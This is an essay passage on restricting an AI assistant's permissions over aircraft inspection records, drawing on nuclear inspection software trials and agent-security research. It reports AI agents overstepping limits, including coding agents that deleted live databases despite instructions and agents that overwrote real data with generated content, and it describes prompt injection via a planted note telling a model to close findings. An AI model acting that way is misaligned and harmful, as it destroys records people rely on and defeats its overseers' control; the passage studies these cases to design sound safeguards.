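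The assistant's permissions for inspection dates should also depend on the type of change. The assistant can enter a first inspection date by copying it from the manual for the mechanic to check. Postponing an inspection is usually a request for more time, so a person should have to make the request and explain why. Moving an inspection earlier is less dangerous but can still ground an aircraft unnecessarily, so the assistant should only propose it.

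Khan and colleagues at IBM suggest a stricter arrangement for a hospital, in which a diagnostic agent can read patient records but can't alter them or issue prescriptions, and must refer any change of treatment to a clinician. The example illustrates their framework and is not a tested deployment. A staging area makes these limits less of a hindrance, since the assistant can still deliver a complete draft with read-only access to the official record.

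An instruction not to close tasks would be a weak way to enforce these limits. The MHRA calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and expects manufacturers to reduce risks through design first.

### Typing errors, duplicates, missing dates and dictation

Fixing an obvious typing error in a signed report can be risky, because the right correction may not be obvious. If a report mentions blade 132 in a row of 40 blades, the number is certainly wrong, but the right one could be 32, 13 or 12. Spelling errors can be just as ambiguous, since "now cracks" might be a slip for "no cracks" or "new cracks".

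If an assistant edits a signed record directly, even to fix a real error, the mechanic's signature ends up on text the mechanic did not sign. The assistant should instead propose the correction, and the mechanic should add it with a name, a date and a reason. A harmless misspelling, such as "balde" for "blade", is usually not worth that much work and can be left alone.

Merging duplicates combines a correction with a deletion. For example, two entries made a week apart may both describe a 0.4 mm nick on blade 23. They could be the same finding entered twice, or two separate measurements. If they are separate, they are evidence that the nick isn't growing, and merging them would destroy that evidence.

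Two incident reports of one event may come from witnesses who noticed different things. The assistant can link the entries as possible duplicates. If a person agrees, the system can count them as one event and still keep both readable.

Filling in a missing date later conflicts with the "contemporaneous" requirement in ALCOA. A mechanic may have finished a job and forgotten to enter the completion date, which American rules require. The assistant could estimate it from the shift roster or the time stamp on a borescope image. The estimate may well be right, but if it is wrong, any inspection interval counted from it will end on the wrong date.

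Knowingly entering a guessed date as fact to make the record look complete begins to resemble falsification. A late entry is honest if the mechanic dates it the day it is written, gives the probable date of the work and explains where that date came from. The assistant may collect the evidence, but it should leave the date field empty until someone who knows the date can fill it in.

Dictation is the hardest of these cases because the rules offer less help. The MHRA treats software that only transcribes a consultation the same as software that only summarises it. Neither is a medical device if it adds no clinical suggestions and a clinician reviews the output. The same applies to software that drafts a discharge letter from the patient's existing record.

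In the opposite example, an agent saves transcripts to the patient record without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. MHRA regards that agent as a medical device, largely because it makes decisions about tests. The example therefore doesn't show whether saving unreviewed transcripts would be enough by itself to make an agent a medical device.

These decisions determine which products need medical device regulation, and they don't establish that the other products are safe to connect to a record. MHRA's guidance doesn't cover the safe use of non-device products. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, partly because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that regulators might treat similar products differently because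 of how companies market them. MHRA's examples partly support this objection, since a summariser becomes a device if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis.

Transcribing and summarising pose different risks to the integrity of a record. Suppose a mechanic says, "Nick on twenty-three, about 0.4, but I couldn't get the probe square to it." A reviewer can catch a wrong word in a transcript by checking it against the recording. A summary might read "Nick on blade 23, 0.4 mm", which has no wrong words but omits the mechanic's doubt about the measurement. The next inspector would then compare a new measurement with the old one without knowing that the mechanic had doubted it.

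An assistant may summarise speech in a draft, but the summary should keep any expressions of doubt, and the mechanic should be able to see the transcript next to it. The company also has to decide whether to keep the recording. Under the PIC/S draft, audio counts as documentation, and companies should treat all data used for quality decisions as raw data. On that principle, a company that relies on a dictated measurement has a good reason to keep the audio.

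### The case for broader write access

The strictest items in the table have drawbacks. The next shift can't see a finding that is still in a staging area, and may work on the engine in the meantime. A mechanic who has to retype the draft into the official record will introduce mistakes that software would have avoided. Confirming 40 entries at 30 seconds each would also take a mechanic 20 minutes of the shift.

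Hospitals make a similar case. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) lists less administrative work and higher productivity among the reasons use of these tools is growing. These benefits explain the demand for drafting, but a tool can save most of the writing time without permission to enter unreviewed text in the record.

Retyping can introduce errors, so the software should copy the measurement into the record automatically and unchanged, but only after the mechanic has confirmed it.

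Delay is a more serious problem, but it can be remedied without giving the assistant write access. The assistant can show the next shift unconfirmed findings in a separate, clearly labeled list, and alert a supervisor if one looks urgent. The list must not change due dates or release anything. A false alarm would still waste someone's time, but it wouldn't put a false statement in the engine's history.

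The workload argument is harder to answer, because confirmation only works if the mechanic spends time on it. Software can reduce the burden by showing only the fields that matter and the source of each value, but if confirmation takes no time at all, the entries aren't being reviewed.

Automatic entries also have a precedent. The PIC/S draft accepts automatically generated reports in batch records, and these may be limited to summaries and exceptions where a company continuously monitors and controls a validated process. An operator doesn't need to confirm every reading from a temperature sensor that records once a minute, because the company can validate the sensor as easily as the scale on a packing line.

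If a scanner reads an engine's serial number from a barcode and a program files an image under that number, a company could reasonably test the whole process and then stop requiring confirmation of each entry. A language model that reads the serial number from a mechanic's notes can get the number wrong in many more ways, so the same exemption would be hard to justify.

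## Image analysis: from finding a defect to deciding what it means

An image model's permissions should depend on how much it interprets the image. Its output can range from "there is something here" to "this blade can stay in service". A barcode scanner that files the image under an engine's serial number does not interpret what the image shows.

### Five steps from the nick to the decision

Five steps lead from the nick on the compressor blade to a decision about the engine. A person or program has to detect the nick, locate it, measure it, classify it and give a disposition.

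Detecting means noticing that an image shows something unusual. A false alarm wastes a few seconds of the mechanic's time. A miss is much worse, because nobody then carries out the other four steps.

Locating a defect means finding where it is on the part as well as where it is in the image. An October 2022 EPRI brief on ultrasonic inspection describes some models that flag a short stretch of data and leave the inspector to find the signal in it, and more detailed ones that draw a box around the signal. On an engine, the location includes the blade number and the position along the edge. Suppose the manual allows nicks 0.5 mm deep over most of the leading edge but only 0.2 mm near the root, where the blade is under more stress. If a 0.4 mm nick is near the root but the software places it slightly too far away, the mechanic will compare it with the 0.5 mm limit and pass it.

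Software that measures a defect comes closer to making the decision, because an error of 0.2 mm can put a nick on the wrong side of the limit. The Aiir borescope software leaves measuring to the mechanic, but some nuclear software is meant to do it. *AI/ML for Core Shroud and Core Barrel UT Analysis* (Seuaciuc-Osorio, 2025) gives the target as detecting cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor's fuel, and measuring their length.

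Classifying means deciding what the mark is, such as a nick, a crack or a smear of oil. If the manual allows small nicks but no cracks, changing the label from "crack" to "nick" can get a rejected blade accepted without changing any number.

The disposition may need less skill than the steps before it, because once the form has a position, a depth and a type, comparing 0.4 with 0.5 is arithmetic. A rule that only bars the assistant from giving dispositions achieves little if the mechanic accepts the software's position, depth and type without checking them. The mechanic should confirm each one against the image.

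Swedish nuclear rules already separate several of these abilities. *PBM2*, a document on qualifying inspection systems, quotes a requirement that the systems reliably "detect, characterise and size" defects in the most important components. Software that is good at detecting defects may be poor at characterising and sizing them.

### Where ASTM draws the line

The *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (E3327, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, covers software that helps people read digital X-ray images of parts. It distinguishes assisted defect recognition, which helps a person reach a conclusion, from automated defect recognition, which makes an "unaided final disposition". Assisted software detects indications, which are signals that may or may not come from a flaw, and it may also classify them. The guide isn't intended for automated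 systems whose results no person reviews.

ASTM therefore draws the line just before the disposition. Software could detect, locate, measure and label the nick and still count as assistance, provided the mechanic makes the decision. This is generous, and ASTM partly compensates by tying the necessary controls to how deeply the software is built into the evaluation. The guide also covers only software whose code and settings stay fixed after qualification, the same condition EPRI set for Ringhals.

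The ASTM guide is for X-ray images, not borescope video, although ASTM notes that some of its concepts may suit other methods. In March 2024 ASTM began a revision, *WK90068* (2024), to extend the guide to digital data from all test methods.

ASTM's distinction is easy to apply when the software flags an image and a person then examines it, but harder to apply to images the software doesn't flag.

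### What screening out does

Screening out means removing images from human view because the software classified them as free of defects. If the mechanic opens only the flagged images, nobody reviews the others, so the software has in effect accepted them. By ASTM's definitions, that looks much more like automated recognition than assistance, though a company could still say truthfully that a person decides about every defect the software finds.

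Suppose an inspection produces 10,000 images, 10 of which show a defect. Suppose also that the software has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the images with defects, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the clean images unflagged.

- Of the 10 images with defects, it flags 9.5 on average and misses 0.5.
- Of the 9,990 clean images, it flags 10%, or 999.
- The mechanic therefore receives about 1,008 images, of which 9 or 10 are real.

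Fewer than one flag in a hundred shows a real defect, even though both percentages sound good. Clean images are so common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

The unflagged pile holds about 8,992 images and, on average, half a defect. That is one defect in roughly 18,000 images, compared with one in 1,000 before sorting, so the software is useful. But nobody will see a defect left in that pile. Across 100 such inspections, the software would leave about 50 defects unflagged, and if its misses are independent, about 40% of the inspections would include at least one missed defect.

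The company can lower the software's threshold so that it flags more images. If sensitivity rose to 99% and specificity fell to 70%, the average number of unseen defects would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, but the mechanic would have about 3,007 images to read. The right setting depends on how serious each kind of error is. ASTM considers letting a bad part into service the more serious error, and inspectors accept the loss of some good parts to avoid it.

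### Eddy-current software in steam generators

Software has helped the nuclear industry read inspection data from steam generator tubes since the early 1980s, according to *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*, a report that Argonne National Laboratory wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American nuclear regulator. In a pressurised water reactor, these thin metal tubes keep the reactor's cooling water apart from the water that becomes steam. Inspectors pass a coil through each tube to induce small electric currents in the metal, called eddy currents. A flaw disturbs these currents, and the software helps to read the resulting signals.

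EPRI's guidelines require two analyses of this data (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2016). In an NRC test designed to imitate field practice, each human team had a primary, a secondary and a resolution analyst, who all reported independently. Software can replace the primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both, and the choice greatly affects what people see.

Most plants first used automated analysis for the second reading of the data. Zetec (2016), which sells such software, cites an EPRI survey presented in 2015 in which over 95% of plants used it this way. A person still reads all the data, and the software can catch what that person missed. Nuclear Plant Journal described the industry as moving towards two automated analyses. Framatome's *AIDA Integrated Data Analysis Platform* (2025) now advertises fully automatic analysis and automated reports.

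When software fills both roles, the EPRI guidelines require the two systems to be independent. Buying from two vendors isn't necessarily enough, because their products may use similar detection methods and miss the same flaws. The guidelines also recommend that at least one human team review how the systems characterised the signals. That review can correct a wrong label, but it is much less likely to reveal a flaw that neither system reported. Flaws can also get past two human readings. At the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, both the primary and the secondary analysis missed several cracks, according to Modern Power Systems' *NRC urges review of bobbin coil data*.

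Argonne tested a widely used Zetec program on a mock-up with hundreds of flaws and compared it with earlier results from human teams. Away from the thick plate that holds the tube ends, the software detected flaws at least as well as the human teams, provided the researchers accepted more false calls. It achieved the higher detection rates by running several sets of rules over the same stretch of tube. Near the top of the plate, where the tubes change shape, it falsely reported flaws in more than 30% of the sound sections and missed some weak signals from real flaws.

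In the NRC report, several causes of missed flaws have little to do with how well the software recognises them. The program applies different rules to different parts of the tube. If it mislabels a support plate, it applies the wrong rules from there on and can miss flaws as a result. It can also miss flaws that fall in gaps between the regions the rules cover. The program ignores any signal below a fixed strength, whereas a human analyst can report any signal that looks wrong, however faint. Rules based on known kinds of damage may also miss a new kind.

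Measurement and classification were less stable than detection. A signal near a support plate measured 2.59 volts under one set of rules and 4.13 volts under another. In another tube, a flaw was on the inner surface according to one set of rules and on the outer surface according to another. An assistant that copied the first available answer into a report would hide this disagreement.

These programs used fixed rules, not machine learning, and Argonne finished its manuscript in 2012, so the numbers are a poor guide to current image models. The failures of coverage and location are still relevant, since a modern borescope model can't find a nick on a blade that the camera skipped.

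### EPRI's reactor-head trials

The Ringhals deployment followed field trials in the United States. In one trial from early 2022, which EPRI describes in detail, the plant's usual contractor inspected the reactor head in the normal way while analysts from EPRI and the software's developer worked separately on the same ultrasonic data.

The team began with data from the plant's previous shutdown. The software flagged about 5% of it, and the review took four hours. The analyst estimated that reading everything would have taken nearly three days. Many flags came from a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes, so the team retrained the model on site with three files from that shutdown and checked it against benchmark data. The flag rate fell to 2%.

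The team then used the retrained model on new data from 78 openings in the head. People had to examine 463 feet of data instead of 4.4 miles. The review took about four minutes per opening, including time to record why the software had raised each flag. EPRI Journal cites an estimate of about 90 minutes to read one opening in full. The assisted review reached the same results as the contractor.

The software flagged suspicious regions, and the inspectors decided what each one meant. About 56% of the flags came from disturbances at the weld or from mechanical marks, which EPRI thinks an inspector should see anyway. Only about 13% had no identifiable cause in the tube.

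The trial was well designed because a full human reading took place alongside the assisted one. But the agreement only shows that the software flagged everything relevant that the contractor found. If both had missed the same crack, the comparison would not have revealed it. EPRI also developed the tool it was testing.

A different EPRI result is better evidence that software can catch what people miss. At one American plant, inspectors had overlooked or misread flaws in several successive inspections. The software flagged 13% of the data from those inspections, including every flawed region each time. EPRI also tested the software on more than five times the data that a normal qualification test requires, and it again flagged every flawed region.

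The on-site retraining taught the model to ignore a harmless signal. This is useful, but the model could also miss a real crack in the same place if the crack produces a similar signal. The benchmark check would catch that problem only if the benchmark contained such cracks.

### The Pacific Northwest tests

Independent tests on a different component gave less reassuring results. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), most of them at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), ran the tests for the NRC and reported them in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*. They tested Box, a commercial system from Trueflaw, which also worked on the Ringhals system.

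The team used laboratory specimens of welds that join pipes and nozzles made of different metals. Most of the specimens contained cracks caused by repeated heating and cooling, and a few had notches cut with electrical sparks. The researchers collected the ultrasonic data with the same procedure used for Box's training data, so the test conditions were fairly favorable to the software. A senior ultrasonic inspector then compared every indication from Box with the known flaws.

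Box detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 40 flaws in total. With so few flaws, the 95% bounds on the detection rate are wide, from about 81% to 99%. Only 44% of the calls the graders counted were correct, so there were roughly 47 false calls alongside the 37 detections. Box's full output contained more marks than this, because it often marked one flaw several times and the graders excluded the repeats.

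A newer version arrived that summer. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* reports that it found every flaw but made more false calls. Argonne found the same trade-off in the older programs. Even finding 40 out of 40 flaws would be compatible with a true miss rate of around 7%.

PNNL's 44% and EPRI's 13% of unexplained flags measure different things, so comparing them does not show that Box had become worse. PNNL counted every mark on something other than a flaw as a false call. EPRI treated a flag on a weld disturbance as appropriate, because an inspector needs to look at it. Many of the flags EPRI considered useful would have been false calls under PNNL's rules.

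The PNNL test also gives more evidence about detection than about the later steps. Box's output included limited location information, so the graders could not measure how closely its boxes matched the flaws. The published results include no figures for the accuracy of its size measurements.

Elen and colleagues identify two main problems. First, a single crack can produce several echoes, including one from its tip, and the software may report each as a separate indication. Second, the training data may not resemble the parts under inspection.

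They illustrate the problem of training data with a research model that was not part of Box. The model learned from a steel plate with four saw cuts. When the researchers applied it to a pipe section with heat-induced cracks, it labelled all 480 data samples as sound, including the 128 that contained a flaw. Its accuracy was still 73%, because the other 352 samples were sound. In the invented engine inspection, software that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

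A model trained on the same plate did much better on another pipe section, which contained both saw cuts and cracks. It found 262 of 270 flawed samples and made no false calls. So a model trained on saw cuts can also find cracks, but a good result on one part is weak evidence that it will work on the next. The same uncertainty applies when a company trains its software on one engine type and then uses it on another.

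PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* (2026) reports that the laboratory was still evaluating an AI screening tool in June 2026. It describes the large savings in inspection time as "expected", which seems appropriate because the evaluation was unfinished.

### Should people read everything?

The first reason for screening out is that full reading is unpleasant. Analysts of reactor-head data work in shifts around the clock, going through it one click at a time. The signals worth a closer look may occupy a quarter of an inch in four miles of data. EPRI earlier advised reducing distractions and letting an analyst finish each opening in one sitting, which helps but doesn't reduce the amount to read. Elen and colleagues also warn of a possible shortage of certified analysts, so plants may be unable to hire enough people to read everything carefully.

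At five seconds per image, a reviewer would need almost 14 hours to check all 10,000 images in the invented inspection, but only 84 minutes to check the 1,008 flagged ones. The reviewer may well do the shorter task better.

Suppose a tired mechanic who reads everything notices 9 of the 10 defects. With screening out, the mechanic sees only the 9.5 that the software flags on average, and has to notice about 95% of those to find 9. In this example, screening out improves safety only if the lighter workload raises the mechanic's own detection rate from 90% to more than about 95%. That is plausible, but establishing it requires measuring the mechanic and the software together, not just showing that the software has a high detection rate.

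This calculation leaves out two reasons to keep full reading. Human lapses are partly random, so a crack that one analyst misses may be obvious to another at the next inspection. A frozen model lacks that variation, so if a crack changes little between inspections, the model may miss it repeatedly and the inspection history will show a series of clean results. Full reading also gives analysts a chance to notice damage that nobody thought to include in the training data.

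The case for screening out is reasonably strong for reactor heads because inspections produce enormous amounts of data, flaws are rare, the inspection method is standardised, and trials have compared the software with full human readings. EPRI Journal reports that regulators support current uses that keep analysts involved, and that analysis with no human review would need substantially more evidence.

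The case is much weaker for the compressor blade. The mechanic already has to turn the rotor and watch each blade pass the camera, so hiding the unflagged images would save little. Borescope pictures also vary with lighting, dirt and the angle of the probe. The speed claims in Pratt & Whitney's announcement are not enough to justify screening out blade images. An airline that wanted to do so should first compare mechanics alone, software alone and the two together on the same set of blades, including types of damage that are hard for the software to detect.

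### Arrangements in between

A company can choose a policy between having people review every image and trusting every unflagged one. The table uses the same invented inspection, and "seen" means only that a person opened the image.

| Arrangement | Images a person opens | Defects nobody sees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything and then checks the software's flags | 10,000 | 0 |
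| A person reads only the flagged images | 1,008 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a lower threshold (99% sensitivity, 70% specificity) | 3,007 | 0.1 |
| A person reads the flagged images and a random 5% of the others | 1,458 | 0.475 |

Using the software as an additional reader is the safest of these but saves the least time. In its 2025 guide, EPRI recommends AI for the independent second review that the nuclear industry requires, and for a utility's checks on its contractors. In a backup role the software needs no qualification, only training for its users. A utility that would otherwise have no time to check its contractor's work can at least examine the parts that the software flags.

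The random sample does little for the mechanic's current inspection. A 5% sample contains about 450 images and has only a 5% chance of including any particular missed defect. It would turn up a missed defect about once in every 40 inspections. Finding no defects in the sample isn't very reassuring either, because that result is statistically compatible with a defect rate of up to about 1 in 150, or about 60 defects among the unflagged images.

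Sampling is much better at revealing when the software fails repeatedly. If a new blade coating made the software miss a type of damage visible in 1% of the unflagged images, the sample would contain four or five examples, and a person would have a good chance of noticing at least one. A company should therefore use random samples to monitor the software across many inspections, but should not treat a clean sample as proof that a particular engine is sound.

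For a particular engine, it makes more sense to choose the extra images deliberately. The mechanic could open every image that fell just below the software's threshold, every blurred or badly lit image, and every image of a blade with an earlier finding. EPRI suggests a similar precaution for ultrasonic data, in which the inspector reads each flagged region and some of the data on either side. This helps when the software flags only one end of a flaw, but not when the flaw is in a region with no flags.

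People can also keep doing full readings for part of the work, as they did at first at Ringhals. A company could require full readings whenever it installs a new software version or starts on a new engine type, and for every tenth engine after that. These readings would cost more than checking a small random sample, but they would also test whether the software had covered every blade.

When 2% of the data is flagged and a reactor is waiting to restart, an analyst has little reason to open the other 98%, even with access to all of it. If a company relies on analysts to check unflagged images, it should specify which ones they must open and give them time to do it.

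By default, the borescope assistant should be allowed to mark and sort images but not hide them. Hiding images should require a separate permission for a named software version, engine part and type of damage, and the company should grant it only after comparing the software's results with a full human reading. The inspection report should also state which images a person examined. If the mechanic opened 1,008 of 10,000 images, reporting "No defects found" for all 10,000 would be misleading. An accurate entry would give both numbers and state that the software alone had cleared the remaining 8,992.

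## Enforcing the limits in software

A company can limit its borescope assistant by putting an instruction, such as "never change an existing entry", in the text that the language model reads before each job. It can also give the assistant a login that has no permission to change entries. The instruction works only if the model follows it, but the record system will reject a change from the restricted login whatever text the model produces.

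Instructions are still worth writing because they describe a good draft and probably make unwanted attempts rarer, but they don't enforce anything. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four general-purpose agents and found that their written security guidance acts only on the model, so text that the model reads later can override it. They recommend treating the model as an untrusted user. The software around a model should enforce limits regardless of what the model outputs, just as an operating system protects its files regardless of what a user types.

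### Why instructions fail

Models sometimes misidentify what they are working on. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorted 199 agent incidents by root cause, and in 25 of them the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong file path, recipient or amount. An instruction not to change other engines' records does not help if the model has confused two engines' serial numbers.

Text in the documents that a model reads can also mislead it. The model receives its instructions and source documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish between them. If a scanned note from a supplier tells the reader to mark earlier findings as closed, the model may treat this as a request. Security researchers call this prompt injection when an attacker plants the text. Untrusted instructions of this kind were the most common cause in the collection, accounting for 82 of the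 199 incidents. That share may partly reflect what researchers look for, since 89 of the incidents were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, and only 72 caused real-world harm.

An agent can also understand its task and go beyond it, as happened in another 27 incidents.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI agent that writes and runs software reportedly deleted a live database on the programming platform Replit. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the deletion happened during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions not to make any. The instructions plainly covered the action, so better wording would probably not have helped.

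PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database and its backups on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A coding agent ran into a login problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds. Rental companies that used the software lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

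This agent also had a written rule. When the company asked what had happened, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requested them. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the reply. The rule didn't literally cover a cloud provider's storage, so the model had to infer that the same caution applied there. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, as is any explanation a model gives of its own output.

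Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used a credential that was meant for a limited function but gave it broad permissions at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The backups were on the same volume as the live data. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed these arrangements more than the model's decision. Crane had an interest in blaming Railway, but Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, supports him on one important point. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

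Tom's Hardware later reported that PocketOS had recovered its data. By then Crane had spent hours with customers, rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Delayed deletion is a good precaution, but it didn't help anyone who needed a booking that weekend and would not help an inspector who needed an engine's history before the next flight.

### A design for the borescope assistant

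Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task needs. PocketOS's agent had much more access than its task needed. No regulator has prescribed a particular design for inspection assistants, but ordinary access controls are enough to build one.

The assistant should have a service account, which is a login that belongs to software rather than a person. If it used the mechanic's login, it could do everything the mechanic can do, including approve work, and the records would not show which of them had acted. Some systems give agents the user's identity. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for scientific computing that ties each agent action to a user, limits it to that user's privileges and lets users approve actions that change something. This approach would give the assistant too much access to maintenance records,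 because a mechanic's privileges include signing, but it suits shared computing, where the facility needs to know who is responsible for a job. The assistant can instead use its service account and record which mechanic it is working for.

The assistant's account should be able to read the official record but not change it, and it should have access only to the part it needs. For a compressor inspection, this means one engine's history and the relevant pages of the manual. An ordinary program should take the engine's serial number from the work order before the model starts, so that the model never chooses the engine. The database checks the account's permissions on every request, so a request to alter an entry fails even if a document has misled the model.

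The assistant should be able to write only to the staging area, and only by adding new versions of its own drafts. If it could replace other inspectors' drafts, a mistake could destroy findings that nobody had yet moved to the record. It should have no access to the backups.

Before each action, a separate program should check the request against fixed rules. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a check that considers who is asking, for what action, on which resource and in what context. They work for SuperAgentX AI and their architecture is a proposal, but it builds on access-control methods that companies already use. For the borescope draft, the program could require that:

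- the action is on the list of permitted actions
- the engine's serial number matches the work order
- the blade number exists in that row
- the reinspection interval is no longer than the manual allows
- the fields for the disposition, the signature and the signing time are empty

The program that checks permissions always gives the same answer to the same request in the same context, so the company can test it thoroughly. A second language model would be a poor substitute, because text that misled the assistant might mislead the second model too.

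The rules should list what the assistant may do and refuse everything else, because a list of forbidden actions will have gaps. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) counted 1,579 experimental trials in which data was lost. In 63 of them, no command that the researchers had classed as destructive had succeeded, and 62 of those included an ordinary write to the lost data or a command that affected the whole server. Real incidents show the same problem on a larger scale. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that 44% involved writes and 39% deletions. Some agents replaced real content with generated data. In an inspection record, this could be worse than a deletion, because the next inspector would see a plausible measurement and have no reason to doubt it.

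The assistant should also have no access to signing credentials, meaning the passwords, cards and cryptographic keys that people use to sign. The mechanic should sign using a separate program that the assistant can't operate.

Finally, a small transfer program should move approved drafts into the official record. It contains no language model and does nothing until a mechanic has signed. It then checks that the signature is genuine, that the signer may approve this kind of work, and that the draft hasn't changed since the signature. It also checks whether anyone has added to the engine's record since the assistant read it, which could make the draft out of date. If all the checks pass, it adds the entry.

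| | Official record | Staging area | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Reads one engine's history | Adds its own drafts | No access |
| Mechanic | Reads, and adds entries by signing drafts | Edits, accepts or rejects drafts | Signs with personal credentials |
| Transfer program | Adds entries, but cannot change or delete them | Reads signed drafts | Checks signatures, but cannot create them |

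The transfer program could now do more damage than any other component, because only it can write AI-drafted text to the record. That is a reason to keep it short enough for a person to read all its code.

An old record system may offer only one kind of login, with full access. In that case, the company can put a small program between the assistant and the system. The program holds the login and gives the assistant only a search function.

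### The nick's path into the record

Suppose the image model marks the nick on blade 23 and the mechanic measures it as 0.4 mm deep, but the language model writes "blade 32" in the draft report.

1. The assistant asks to save the draft. The rule check finds the right engine, a blade number that exists in a row of 40, and an empty signature field, so it allows the request.
2. The mechanic opens the draft beside the image. The staging area freezes the text at this point, so that the assistant can't change it while the mechanic is reading.
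3. The mechanic notices the wrong number, changes it to 23, enters the disposition and signs.
4. The transfer program checks the signature and the text, and adds the entry to the engine's record.

If the mechanic doesn't notice the wrong blade number, the transfer program will copy "32" into the record. The rule on blade numbers won't catch the error because both numbers are valid. The company could have the borescope software store the blade number with each image, so that the rule check could compare it with the number in the draft and stop the draft if they differ. This works for anything the system stores in a separate field, but no fixed rule can check whether a sentence describes the damage fairly.

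Suppose a misleading note in the engine's history leads the model to request that the inspection task be closed. The rule check rejects the request because closing tasks is not on its list. Even if the list is wrong, the record system still blocks the request because the service account can't write to the record. The note may still distort the wording of the draft, so the mechanic has to read the draft carefully.

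### Permissions in current agents

A company that bought a general-purpose agent would probably have to build much of this design itself. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 papers and systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users set an agent's permissions. Eight were peer-reviewed publications. In May and June 2026, they also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex.

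The research proposals differ in how permissions are specified. In six of them, users write the permissions in ordinary language. Another five predict the permissions from context, such as the user's request, without asking the user. Others use menus with choices like "always", "once" and "never", or rules with a fixed structure, and one accepts rules written as program code. Ordinary language is the easiest for users, but it has to be turned into a rule, and a language model that does this may get the rule wrong before the agent has done anything.

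Twelve of the 21 systems enforce permissions without relying on an AI's judgement, either through ordinary program code or by asking the user each time. Eleven define their permissions in a mathematically precise form, and 12 require little effort from users. None does all three, and no one has proved that the enforcement code in any of them is correct. Michael and Roesner think such a proof would be worth the effort, because enforcement code is a small part of an agent and has to work even when the rest misbehaves. The borescope design's rule check and transfer program are good candidates for proof for the same reason.

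The commercial agents did worse. They mostly either asked for permission very often or let an AI reviewer decide, sometimes giving the user little control. With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot once approved the creation of an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and its agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. An unsent email draft is harmless, but a company that relies on a permission setting should test it. The researchers could only observe these products from outside, and the products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

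The survey covers permissions that individual users set and excludes systems that only apply one policy to everyone. For aircraft records, the company usually wants one policy for everyone. Michael and Roesner count it as a weakness that only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. A mechanic should be able to stop the assistant or restrict it further, but not to give it more access because a job is running late.

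### Approval fatigue

People develop approval fatigue when they get so many permission requests that they start approving them by habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied it among software practitioners who use AI agents. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Volunteers reported these habits themselves, so the true figures may well be worse.

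Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Testing that would require mixing in requests that users should refuse and counting how many they approve. An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, came close to this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

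In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. So a permission request can still work as a safeguard if it is rare and clearly about something important.

### Fewer requests or fixed prohibitions

Suppose the assistant asks the mechanic before each of six steps: opening the engine's history, reading the manual, loading the images, saving a draft, saving a revision and creating the entry. For 40 drafts, the mechanic gets 240 requests, and only 40 are for a step that affects the official record. By the time an important one appears, the mechanic has probably been clicking "allow" for an hour. The design above lets the assistant take the first five steps without asking, because it can't do much harm with them, and leaves only the 40 requests that need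 the mechanic's judgement.

The practitioners seem comfortable with this kind of trade-off. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permissions when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment.

A fixed prohibition doesn't depend on the mechanic's attention, so it is as strict at the end of a night shift as at the beginning. It will sometimes block a sensible action. This matters little for the actions barred to the borescope assistant, because the mechanic can still do them personally. But if a prohibition gets in the way every day, someone will eventually give the assistant a broader login to get the work done. The company should review refused requests periodically and, if a rule is too strict, change it openly.

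In Yan's experiment, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action individually or leaving the decision to an AI reviewer. However, the participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make most of the decisions later. This is a good reason not to leave each mechanic to write the rules, but it is weak evidence about prohibitions that a company sets and tests itself.

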